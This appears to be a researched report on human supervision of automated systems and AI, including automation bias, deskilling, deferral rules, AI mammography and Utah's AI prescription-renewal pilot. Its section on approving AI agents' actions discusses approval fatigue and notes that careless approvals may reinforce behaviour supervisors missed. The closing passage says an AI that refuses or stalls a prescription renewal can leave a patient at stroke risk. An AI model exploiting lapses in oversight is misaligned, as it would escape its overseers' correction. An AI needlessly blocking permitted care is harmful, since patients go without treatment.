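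Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. She was concerned that the automated plants of her day relied on former manual operators, whose successors would never have run a plant by hand.

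People are poorly suited to watching for rare faults. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour if very little happens. Making operators write down the readings does not solve this, since people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can detect the faults instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails.

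Checking the computer's decisions is harder still. If designers install a computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than people can, the operator cannot check its reasoning as it works and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", because the designers have already concluded that human judgement is not good enough.

She wanted a reliable automatic response to failures that develop within seconds, so she was not arguing for less automation in general. If engineers could not provide such a response and the consequences would be unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the process. For slower failures, she recommended that operators practice, either in a simulator or by taking manual control for a short period in each shift. The most dependable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators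 get the least practice at work.

### Following a faulty aid

Cummings drew on experiments in which people received advice from a computer that was sometimes wrong. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes one with 80 students. They used a joystick to track a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press the correct button when a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point. Half had a monitoring aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told them the aid could make mistakes but the gauges and map were always right.

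The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed 41% of these six, compared with 3% for students without it. The aid also gave six false instructions, which the gauges or map contradicted, and the students followed about two-thirds of them. They did so even though they underestimated the aid. On average, they guessed that it announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%.

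These figures make the aid look harmful, but students who had it did better overall. The table gives the average number of correct responses.

| Events | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 71.9 | 83.0 |
| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| 6 with a false instruction from the aid | 6.0 (they received no instruction) | 2.1 |
| All 100 | 83.7 | 88.7 |

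With the aid, the students gave about 11 more correct responses on the events it handled correctly and about six fewer on the 12 it did not. They were therefore better off with it unless mistakes on those 12 events did more than about 1.8 times as much harm as other mistakes.

The experiment did not include a machine working alone, but a computer that carried out the aid's instructions would have been right 88 times out of 100, more often than the students without the aid and almost as often as the students with it. With perfect supervision, the students would have corrected the aid on the other 12 events and scored 100, but they achieved almost none of that gain.

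Skitka also tested some remedies with another 144 students. Working in pairs did not reduce either kind of error, and neither did adding the word "verify" to each instruction, which is discouraging for organisations that rely on a second reviewer or an on-screen reminder. Students who learned about both errors beforehand followed fewer false instructions than those given ordinary training (2.6 out of six, compared with 3.8), but missed just as many unannounced events.

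Automated aids can mislead professionals too. In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (2001), Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder had 27 pilots fly 20 simulated approaches in which ice formed on the aircraft. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a display reporting the icing, and nine had a display showing commands for responding to it. Both displays helped when they were accurate, but pilots with inaccurate displays did worse than those with no aid, especially when the display gave wrong commands. This supports Parasuraman and colleagues' advice to be more cautious about automating decisions than about automating information.

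Endsley and Kaber's experiment, which Cummings cited in support of full automation, only partly supports it. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, 30 people worked on a simulated control task at various levels of automation, and the automation sometimes failed. Automating the execution of decisions helped most in normal operation but made recovery harder after a failure. Automating the choice between options reduced people's workload but improved performance only slightly. When the person and the computer generated the options jointly, they did worse than either alone.

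Cummings also gave an example from her own field, a prototype for redirecting Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. Its users tended to accept the missile the computer recommended without looking for reasons to choose another.

These studies are good evidence that people rely too much on imperfect advice, but weak evidence for giving the decision to a person. Most of them compare people who have advice with people who don't. To choose between a person and the machine, a designer also needs to know how well the machine would do by itself, and in the student experiment it would have done better than the unaided person.

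### Better routine work, worse recovery

A single experiment with 30 people cannot settle how the level of automation affects people. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, describes their team's 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation (DOA). They expected people with more automation to do better while it worked and worse when it failed. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

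The experiments measured such different things that the team compared only rankings. Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings agree, from −1 for exactly opposite to 1 for identical. If there are no ties, it is the share of pairs that are in the same order in both rankings, minus the share in opposite orders. Suppose performance is expected to improve with more automation, but people perform worst with low automation, best with medium and in between with high. Two of the three pairs are in the expected order and one is not, so tau is 2/3 − 1/3, or about 0.33.

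| Measure | Experiments | Average tau with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Manual performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. All the results were statistically significant except the one for workload, which narrowly missed the usual threshold. More automation therefore tended to improve routine work but weaken recovery, and the team found no medium level of automation that avoided this trade-off.

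The trade-off was sharpest in six experiments that compared automation that only analysed information with automation that also selected an action. Tau was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for recovery. A plausible explanation is that people who still have to choose an action keep following the situation. Only two of the six experiments measured recovery, so the −0.90 is much less reliable than it looks.

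Worse recovery alone doesn't rule out more automation. As an invented example, suppose that with high automation a team handles 99% of routine cases correctly but only 40% of cases in which the automation has broken down. With low automation, the figures are 97% and 70%. High automation then produces fewer errors as long as breakdowns affect less than about 6% of cases. If an error during a breakdown does ten times as much harm as a routine error, high automation does less harm only when breakdowns affect less than about 0.7% of cases. The meta-analysis doesn't provide real figures for this comparison because rankings do not show how large each effect is.

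### Students and professionals

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubt that the trade-off applies to skilled operators at all. They point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 experiments tested anyone other than students, and that most of the 18 used simple laboratory tasks. Among those four, more automation went with worse routine performance in one, better performance in another (Sarter and Schroeder's icing study) and no difference in the other two. Only one of the four, a study of air traffic controllers, measured recovery after a breakdown, and it found no effect.

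The two critics also had evidence from a realistic simulator of a nuclear power plant, where licensed crews worked through procedures with four levels of automation. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019) reports that the crews' situation awareness rose with automation, the opposite of the prediction. Neither their workload nor their performance when something failed changed measurably.

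Wickens and colleagues concede that the meta-analysis had few real operators, but they argue that the nuclear experiment did not test their claim. A valve in the plant failed, while the computer system that supported the crew kept working. An aid that still works during an emergency may well help people deal with it. The experiment also did not measure routine performance, and its awareness test covered which readings mattered rather than what the readings were. With only eight crews in each group, it could have missed a real effect.

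This reply is convincing on the main point, because nobody can observe how people cope without an aid if it never fails. But it does not supply the missing evidence about professionals, and Wickens and colleagues call the question open. The nuclear result is still useful to a designer, because a common kind of emergency is a plant fault during which the computer keeps working.

The operators' opinions fit the trade-off better than their measured performance did. In Jamieson and Skraaning's *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), crews reported more difficulty staying involved in the work as automation increased. Feeling less involved may be an early sign of a problem the performance measures missed, or it may have little effect on what trained crews do.

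The same slides describe an attempt to assign a level of automation to six realistic plant scenarios by counting active controllers, automatic protections and manual actions. The researchers could justify almost any ranking, depending on the formula they used, and took this as a reason to doubt the whole idea of levels. The objection is weaker if designers assign a level to each function, such as closing one valve, instead of to an entire plant.

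### Skills that fade or never form

Bainbridge expected operators to lose both manual skill and knowledge, but pilots do not seem to lose them equally. Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots' instrument scanning and hand-flying were a little rusty but mostly adequate. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising failed instruments, which are skills that an unanticipated event is likely to require.

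A study of colonoscopy suggests that doctors' performance without AI can drop within months of its introduction. Doctors use colonoscopy to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous, and AI can highlight suspicious areas on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these patients in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% in the three months after.

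Since the study was not a randomised experiment, the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed as well. Three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill, so they may simply have become less attentive when the AI was off. That would be no better for patients, but the remedy would be different, because a tired or distracted doctor does not need retraining.

Such a decline matters more the more often people have to work unaided. Suppose introducing AI raises a hospital's adenoma detection rate by six percentage points in examinations that use it and lowers the rate by six points in those that don't. The hospital then finds more adenomas overall if it uses AI in more than half of its examinations. If it uses AI in every examination, the decline has little effect until the system fails, when all its doctors will be out of practice at the same time.

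Beginners may never acquire the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library, half of them with an AI assistant. Those with the assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, while the others averaged 67%. Some kept learning by asking the AI to explain the code, but those who let it do most of the work learned least. The study covered only one lesson, so it can't show what happens over a career, but the result fits Bainbridge's concern about operators who have never run the plant themselves.

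### Are two heads better than one?

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) analysed 106 experiments in their meta-analysis *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The shortfall against the better one was 0.23 standard deviations, usually considered a small effect. This matters because the case for keeping a person in the decision often assumes that a person and a machine will catch each other's mistakes.

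The combination tended to do better than either people or the AI alone when people outperformed the AI, but adding a person tended to make the result worse when the AI outperformed people. Combinations also did worse on decisions than on creative work, such as writing text. The average is now mainly of historical interest, because the experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023 and most of them used much weaker systems than those of 2026. But as AI improves, it outperforms people more often, and those are the cases where combinations did badly.

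The problem also appeared in a later experiment, in which Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 US doctors written cases to diagnose (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). Doctors who could consult GPT-4, a language model from 2023, scored 76%, and those with only their usual reference sources scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, yet access to it barely improved doctors' scores. One limitation is that the researchers had carefully written the cases and the model's instructions, whereas real patients do not come with a prepared summary.

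AI assistance can still be valuable. *Generative AI at Work* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, 2025) reports that customer-support staff resolved about 15% more problems an hour when AI suggested replies, and that inexperienced staff gained most. But the comparison was with staff who had no AI, so it does not show whether the AI alone would have done better or worse.

### When AI alone beats a person with AI

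In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for these mixed results. They start from the fact that a person and an AI system often base their judgements on the same evidence. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has a disease, and a doctor and an AI each recognise 70% of real cases and wrongly suspect the disease in 1% of healthy people. If one of them suspects the disease and the other's view is unknown, the probability that the patient has it is about 6.5%. If both suspect it and they used independent evidence, the probability rises to 83%.

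But if the doctor and the AI rely on the same blood test and always make the same mistakes, their agreement adds no information and the probability remains 6.5%. A doctor who treats the AI's opinion as independent would still believe it is 83%, a mistake Amin and colleagues call correlation neglect.

Their model concerns the estimation of an unknown number, such as the concentration of gas in a room. Precision is a measure of how much information someone has, and equals 1 divided by the variance of their error. Let P be the precision of what everybody knows beforehand, H that of the person's own information and A that of the AI's. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's information that the person already has. The expected squared errors are

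person alone: 1 / (P + H)

AI alone: 1 / (P + A)

person with AI: 1/T + 2λA/T², where T = P + H + A

The last formula applies to a person who knows how accurate both sources are but treats them as independent. Its second term is the penalty for the overlap. The table shows what happens as the AI improves when P and H are both 1 and the overlap is 60%.

| AI's precision (A) | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI | Best choice |
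|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.833 | 0.504 | Person alone |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.467 | Person with AI |
| 1.5 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.433 | AI alone |

A weak AI makes the person's estimates slightly worse, because it mostly repeats what the person already knows and the person counts that information twice. An AI about as good as the person improves the estimates. Once the AI's precision passes about 1.21, the person makes more of its estimates worse than better, so the AI should decide alone.

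This threshold falls as the overlap grows. With an overlap of 45%, the AI has to be about 55% more precise than the person before it should decide alone. With an overlap of 75% or more, it only has to be more precise than the person, and combining the two is never the best choice. The gas operator who smells paint has information that the detector lacks, so the overlap between them is low. An official who reviews an AI's decision by rereading the same file probably has a high overlap with the AI.

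Amin and colleagues conclude that automation eventually becomes the better choice if AI keeps improving and people do not learn to use it better. That conclusion depends on correlation neglect, because someone who allowed correctly for the overlap would never do worse with AI than the AI does alone. In the last row of the table, though, even this person would have an error of 0.397, compared with 0.400 for the AI, and so small a gain might not justify their salary. The conclusion also assumes that the AI can get enough information to pass the threshold, which it may not if the decisive facts never reach a computer.

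Real people also make mistakes that the model leaves out. It assumes the person weighs the AI according to its true accuracy, but the students in Skitka's experiment followed false instructions that their own gauges contradicted. The model also treats the person's own information as fixed. Suppose the AI's precision is 1.0 and years of supervision halve the person's information, including the part that overlaps with the AI's. The combined error of the person and the AI then rises from 0.467 to 0.496, which removes almost all the advantage over the AI alone. A combination that performs well in a two-hour trial may therefore perform no better than the AI alone after a few years.

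### Approving what an agent does

AI agents give their supervisors far more to check than a gas detector does. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe people who must do their own work with an agent while judging whether each of its actions is safe. To judge this properly, they would need to follow the agent's plan, tool choices and past actions, but the agent produces all this faster than anyone can read it. After many requests for permission, people stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue.

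Suppose an agent asks for permission 300 times a day and one request in 3,000 is harmful. A supervisor who spends a minute on each request needs five hours a day and meets a harmful one about every ten days. A supervisor who spends five seconds on each needs only 25 minutes, and this seems to work just as well on the roughly nine days in ten when no harmful request arrives. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on watching for rare events suggests that the careful supervisor would not stay careful for long.

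Supervisors also look for shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced programmers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. But an agent can depart from its plan, and faulty code can pass its tests. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that if developers use people's approvals to train later agents, careless approvals may reinforce the behaviour that the supervisors failed to notice.

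Their paper is a position paper that relies largely on earlier research about other kinds of automation, so it does not establish how many harmful actions supervisors miss. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports how people use its coding agent. New users let the agent act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users.

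These users seem to have moved from approving every action to stepping in when something looked wrong. This may be complacency, or it may be sensible, since someone who stops approving trivial commands has more time to think about the important ones. The figures do not show which, because they do not include how many of the agent's serious mistakes the users caught.

Mitchell and colleagues want developers to build in deliberate pauses at important decisions, and employers to rotate supervisors and give them work that maintains their skills. These suggestions are reasonable but worth testing first, because Skitka found that the word "verify" on the screen, also a reminder to think, made no difference.

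Planting harmful requests and counting how many the supervisors approve would show whether such measures work. Approving a planted request must not cause any damage. The requests also have to be rare and hard to recognise, because people who expect a test every hour will pay more attention than usual.

### Waiting for a tool that is clearly better

Some researchers conclude from this evidence that organisations should generally not use an algorithmic tool for high-stakes decisions unless it is significantly better than people at the task. Staff stop checking a tool that is right most of the time, which is dangerous if it still makes serious mistakes. The lack of checking matters much less once the tool is dependable enough. On this view, an automatic gearbox is safe to leave alone, but a car that drives itself well and still needs a driver to watch the road is not.

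The same researchers allow an exception for tools that are obviously unreliable, because people remain alert when they use them. Such a tool can still help if it has information that its user lacks. The researchers urge great caution even here, since people may come to trust the tool as it improves, even though it is still not reliable enough to justify that trust.

The rule is sensible for a tool that people are supposed to supervise, but it combines two standards that can differ widely: being more accurate than people and being reliable enough to leave unchecked. A tool that is wrong in 5% of cases is better than people who are wrong in 10%, but it is still far too unreliable to leave unchecked. If the tool decides alone, complacency doesn't affect the result, and the organisation only has to compare the harm from the tool's errors with the harm from people's errors. Complacency matters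 a great deal when a person stays in charge of the tool, and that person may add delay and expense without catching many of the errors.

Waiting for a better tool can also lead to avoidable errors. If people make 1,000 serious errors a year and an available tool would make 700, a hospital that waits five years for a tool that makes 100 will have 1,500 more errors during the wait than if it had used the available tool. The rule can also exclude useful combinations of person and AI. In the second row of the table for Amin and colleagues' model, the AI was no better than the person, but the two together did better than either alone.

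An organisation should therefore compare the person alone, the machine alone and the person with the machine. People in the last group should have worked with the machine for several months, because new users have had no time to become complacent or lose their skills. The test should also include cases where the machine is wrong or switched off. A hospital might find that its doctors do best with the AI, that the AI alone does almost as well, and that doctors who are used to it do much worse without it. The hospital would then have good reason to keep using the AI with its doctors, and to schedule regular examinations without it before the first system outage.

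## Automating some cases and handing over the rest

A hospital that compares its doctors, its AI and the two together may find that the AI does best with some patients and the doctors with others. It can then let the AI decide the cases it handles well and send the rest to a doctor, provided that someone or something can tell the two groups apart beforehand.

### A rule for each case

Suppose an online shop has a program that approves or rejects refund requests. A wrong decision costs €200 on average, because the shop either pays a fraudster or loses an honest customer. An employee's review costs €4 in working time and is wrong for 1% of requests. For each request, the program also estimates the probability, e, that its decision is wrong.

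If the program decides, the expected cost is e × €200. If the employee decides, it is €4 for the review plus 1% of €200 for possible mistakes, or €6. In general, the program should decide when

e·C < r + h·C

where C is the cost of an error, r is the cost of a review and h is the reviewer's error rate. Dividing by C gives

e < r/C + h

In the example, the limit is 4/200 + 0.01, or 3%. The shop should hand over any request for which the program's estimated error is higher. At an estimated error of 2%, the program is twice as likely to be wrong as the employee, but it should still decide, because a review would cost €4 and prevent only €2 worth of errors.

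The engineer C. K. Chow published the original rule in 1970 for pattern-recognition programs with a "reject option", which let them decline to answer. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), declining counts as a fifth as bad as an error, so the program answers a yes-or-no question only if its estimated probability of being right is above 80%. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) explains that Chow's rule is the special case in which whoever takes over is always right. In that case h is zero, and the shop's limit would be 2%.

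The table applies the rule to 1,000 invented requests.

| Requests | Program's error rate | Cost if the program decides | Cost if staff decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 easy ones | 0.5% | €800 | €4,800 |
| 150 average ones | 2% | €600 | €900 |
| 50 difficult ones | 20% | €2,000 | €300 |
| All 1,000 | 1.7% | €3,400 | €6,000 |

If staff take only the 50 difficult requests, the total cost is €1,700, half the cost of leaving everything to the program. The shop also makes fewer mistakes, about 7.5 on average, compared with 17 for the program alone and 10 for the staff alone.

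The limit should also vary with the amount at stake. The program can decide with an estimated error of up to 11% if a mistake costs €40, but only up to 1.2% if it costs €2,000.

### Confident mistakes

The rule depends on how accurately the program estimates its own chance of error. The shop can test these estimates on past requests. Where the program estimated a 2% chance of error, about 2% of its decisions should turn out to be wrong. But estimates that were accurate for last year's requests can be wrong for a new kind of fraud.

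Suppose fraudsters start sending AI-generated photographs of broken goods. The pictures look like the genuine ones in the program's training data, so the program estimates a 0.5% chance that it is wrong and pays, although it is almost certainly wrong. The rule sends only ambiguous cases to staff, so it can miss an unfamiliar case that doesn't look ambiguous. The gas plant's classifier had the same problem when it gave paint fumes a 99.3% probability of being a leak.

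If five of the 800 easy-looking requests are frauds of this kind, the total cost rises from €1,700 to about €2,700, which is still less than half the cost of having staff review everything. Full review becomes cheaper only at about 22 such frauds per 1,000 requests, and only if staff would recognise them. The shop can therefore tolerate some cases where the system is confident but wrong, but it has to notice when they become common.

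Random checks are one way to find out. Reviewing 5% of the 950 requests that the program keeps would cost about €190. The sample would have a 23% chance of including a new fraud if the 950 contained five, and a 68% chance if they contained 22.

### Knowing what the reviewer is good at

The employee's 1% error rate is an average over all requests, but the program hands over the difficult ones. If staff get 15% of those wrong, each handover costs €34, compared with €40 if the program decides, and the limit rises from 3% to 17%. If staff do no better than the program on these requests, reviewing them only adds cost.

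The shop therefore needs to know how likely a reviewer is to be wrong about each request. In learning to defer, engineers train a model to estimate this as well. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) treats "ask the expert" as one more answer the model can give. During training, the model incurs a penalty for its own error if it answers and for the expert's error if it defers.

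Suppose staff easily spot faked damage in photographs but rarely notice customers who abuse the returns policy across hundreds of orders. The program's predictions may be equally uncertain for both. A model trained this way would hand the photographs to staff and decide the repeat returns itself. It could also focus on learning the cases that staff find hardest.

*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) develops a method for adding a similar rule to a model already in use, without retraining it. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) deals with cases where several reviewers have different strengths and limited workloads, and where some errors are more serious than others. Workload limits are important because a good rule doesn't help if requests pile up, as they did when Waymo's cars stalled at dark junctions.

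These methods need records of what reviewers decided in similar cases and whether those decisions were right. The records become outdated if reviewers lose skill or attention. They also contain no examples of types of fraud that nobody has seen yet, so random checks are still needed even with learning to defer.

### Breast scans that nobody reads

Breast screening suits the rule because most scans show no cancer and reading them takes a lot of skilled work. In the UK's programme, two specialists read every scan, and the country has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs, according to *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* discusses one way to save time in Norway, which is to have AI sort the scans by risk before anyone reads them.

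In *An Artificial Intelligence–based Mammography Screening Protocol for Breast Cancer* (2022), Andreas Lauritzen and colleagues tested the strongest version of this idea on past scans from 114,421 Danish women. In their simulation, AI cleared the low-risk scans and recalled the women with the highest risk scores for further tests, while radiologists read only the scans in between.

| | Radiologists read every scan | AI decides the clearest cases |
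|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected | 791 | 779 |
| Healthy women recalled | 2,107 | 1,578 |
| Scans read by radiologists | 114,421 | 42,836 |

For each additional cancer that the AI arrangement missed, about 44 fewer healthy women were recalled and radiologists had about 6,000 fewer scans to read. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the radiologists would do with the time. It might be a good exchange if they screened women who would otherwise wait months, but a poor one if the hospital cut their jobs.

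A large Swedish trial, MASAI, tested a more cautious arrangement on real patients. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary double reading or to AI-supported reading, in which one radiologist read the lower-risk scans and two read the highest-risk ones. Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that the AI group needed 44% fewer readings. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the other.

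Some of the extra cancers found at screening might never have caused harm, so finding more does not prove that fewer were missed. A better test is how many women are diagnosed with cancer between one screening and the next. In 2026 Jessie Gommers and colleagues reported 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. The difference could be due to chance, but the results are good evidence that the AI arrangement was not much worse.

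MASAI supports replacing the second reader for most scans. It gives weaker support for also removing the first reader, because a radiologist still looked at every scan. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of research from 2015 to 2025, likewise concludes that the evidence favours AI as a second reader but does not yet justify replacing radiologists with it.

The review also found that accuracy varied widely. It measured accuracy as the probability that AI gives a scan with cancer a higher score than a scan without it. The average was 0.89, but a new screening programme could expect anything from 0.73 to 0.96. A hospital should therefore test the AI on its own patients before letting it clear any scans. Radiologists should also read a random sample of the cleared scans, because missed cancers may otherwise go undiscovered for years.

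### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026 Utah began testing the use of AI to renew prescriptions for long-term illnesses, a decision that doctors often treat as routine. State and federal laws do not normally allow an AI program to do this. But Utah waived its requirements, and the federal Food and Drug Administration signalled that it would not intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

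The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement* (2026) lets an AI run by the company Doctronic renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but not start or change a treatment. The AI checks the patient's identity, a photograph of the medicine label and a national database of dispensed prescriptions. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health.

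The AI must pass the request to a doctor if the database shows a newer prescription with a different dose, if the case falls outside the medical guidelines, or if an answer raises a safety concern. A pharmacist can also send any renewal to a doctor. Because the AI's conditions for handing over a case are fixed, the decision does not depend entirely on its own estimate of its errors.

The state also limited the list to about 190 drugs. The list excludes controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that require routine laboratory tests, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). This is a form of enveloping because it removes many situations in which the AI would lack important information.

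Under the agreement, a doctor checks the renewals for the first 250 patients before they reach a pharmacy. Doctronic planned to review a random 10% after that, according to Fortune (2026). If the first 250 patients had no serious errors, the rule of three would show only that the error rate was below 1.2%, with 95% confidence. The sample would also include little more than one patient per drug. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* describes the requirement as 250 renewals for each class of drug, which would be much stronger evidence, but the figure in the agreement is 250 patients.

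ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations* summarises the first five months of results, which work out as follows for every 100 requests.

| The AI's choice | Doctor agreed | Doctor disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (72) | 65.5 | 6.5, in which the doctor wanted more information |
| Hand over to a doctor (28) | 19.3 | 8.7, in which the doctor thought the AI was too cautious |

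If the AI had decided alone, about 9% of its renewals would have gone ahead without information that a doctor wanted, such as a laboratory result. Not all of these renewals would have been wrong, and the state says the disagreements carried at most a minor to moderate risk. Still, this is far more disagreement than the 99.2% agreement rate Doctronic advertised would suggest. That rate came from a study of a different task, writing treatment plans for 500 urgent-care patients.

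The evidence has other limits. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the sample was small and that Doctronic's own doctors judged the AI's decisions. The state has since started an independent review. About three months into the test, the state had received no reports of serious harm but also had no robust evidence of benefit, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

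In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the programme, partly because patients who keep renewing a medicine without an examination may stay on an unsuitable treatment for years. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a doctor was reviewing every renewal. This reply answers the concern only for the first phase, before doctors stop reviewing every renewal.

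The harder problem is missing information. The database shows which medicines a pharmacy dispensed, but not whether the patient has since developed kidney disease or whether a hospital doctor decided to stop the drug. If the patient doesn't mention it, nothing prompts the AI to hand over the case, and it can be confidently wrong here too.

The state decided against requiring access to full health records, because an estimated 22% of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider and the rule might exclude the people who need the service most. It recommended instead that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video appointment. It also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and tightening the rules for several other drugs. For example, patients taking certain drugs that prevent blood clots would have to answer questions about bleeding,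 and a single "yes" would send the request to a doctor.

The fair comparison for the AI is with ordinary renewals, which are often less careful than patients might assume. The state notes that doctors may approve them from a queue without looking closely at recent test results. The published results of the Utah test do not yet show how the AI compares with this practice, because they measure only how often doctors agreed with the AI.

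By October, Utah was also testing systems from the companies Legion, Nolla and August (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). Doctronic's doctors were still approving every renewal in August, which kept its system at level 5 on the automation scale.

### Moving control during operation

Refund requests and prescriptions arrive one at a time, but flying an aircraft or running a power plant is continuous, so designers have to decide when control should pass between the person and the automated system. Inagaki points out that pilots divide the work differently in each phase of a flight. They usually control both direction and height during take-off, often leave both to the autopilot in cruise, and may take back control of one for the descent.

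In adaptive automation, the division of work between person and machine changes during operation according to set criteria, as it did when authority passed from pilot to computer near the take-off decision speed. *Adaptive Automation: Current Status and Challenges* (O'Hara and Higgins, 2020) reviews the research for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The table shows the main kinds of trigger it discusses for these changes, with a typical weakness of each.

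| Trigger | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's command | The operator presses a button to get help | Asking for help is extra work at a busy moment |
| A critical event | A turbine shuts down | Some operators may not need the change |
| The operator's performance | The operator misses a task | Help arrives after performance has already fallen |
| Measured workload | Sensors record heart or brain activity | The signals change quickly, and movement disturbs them |
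| A model of the operator | A program predicts that the operator will soon be overloaded | The prediction may be wrong |

Combining triggers can make up for some of these weaknesses, though O'Hara and Higgins found too little research to recommend a particular combination. Operators generally prefer to give the command themselves. Citing Inagaki and Sheridan, O'Hara and Higgins add that people may accept a machine that does what they failed to do, but are more reluctant to accept one that stops them from doing what they want.

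Every change of control makes extra work, because people have to notice it and figure out what they are now responsible for. If the automation takes over whenever measured workload exceeds 70 on some scale, and the reading wavers between 69 and 71, control could change every few seconds. To avoid this, engineers could have the automation take over at 80 and hand back at 60, or require each arrangement to last a minimum time. O'Hara and Higgins found no research that established what the minimum should be.

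Periodically handing a task back to operators may keep them in practice. In a 1996 flight-simulation experiment described in O'Hara and Higgins's review, a computer monitored the engines but periodically gave the job to the participants. After doing the monitoring themselves, participants were about 66% better at detecting later failures of the automation. This was the only direct test of failure detection that O'Hara and Higgins found, and the participants were not professional pilots.

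Nuclear plants had few adaptive systems at the time of the review. One example was the control system for normal operation in General Electric's Advanced Boiling Water Reactor. Operators can choose manual, semi-automatic or automatic control, but the system returns to manual after an abnormal event, such as an emergency shutdown of the reactor.

Handing control to people in an emergency seems unwise if they need time to understand what has happened. It is more reasonable in a reactor, where separate automatic safety systems can give the operators that time. A car that returned control two seconds before a collision would give its driver almost no time to understand the situation.

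### Safe states and trading halts

A machine that hands over a decision needs something safe to do until a person is ready. Stock exchanges, for example, can stop trading. If the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, falls 7% below the previous day's close, all US stock markets halt for 15 minutes. They halt again at 13% and close for the day at 20%. The first two halts apply only before 3:25 p.m. The rule stopped trading four times in March 2020.

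A pause can help even if it is too short for anyone to think carefully. On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell sharply within minutes as computers and people sold to each other in a market with too few buyers. An automatic rule stopped trading in an important futures contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices stabilised and soon began to recover.

A trading halt is fairly safe because shareholders keep their shares and can use the time to check whether the news justifies the price. But people who urgently need cash cannot sell, and the expectation of a halt can make a fall worse. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes if the market fell 5%, and for the rest of the day if it fell 7%. On 7 January trading ended within half an hour of opening, probably in part because investors rushed to sell before the market closed. The regulator suspended the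 rule that evening.

Stopping is much more dangerous for an aircraft in flight than for a robotaxi, and even a stationary robotaxi can block an ambulance. In medicine, a patient who suddenly stops taking apixaban, one of the blood-clot drugs on Utah's list, has a higher risk of a stroke. An AI that refuses to renew the prescription, or passes the request to a doctor who does not answer for a week, can leave the patient exposed to that risk.

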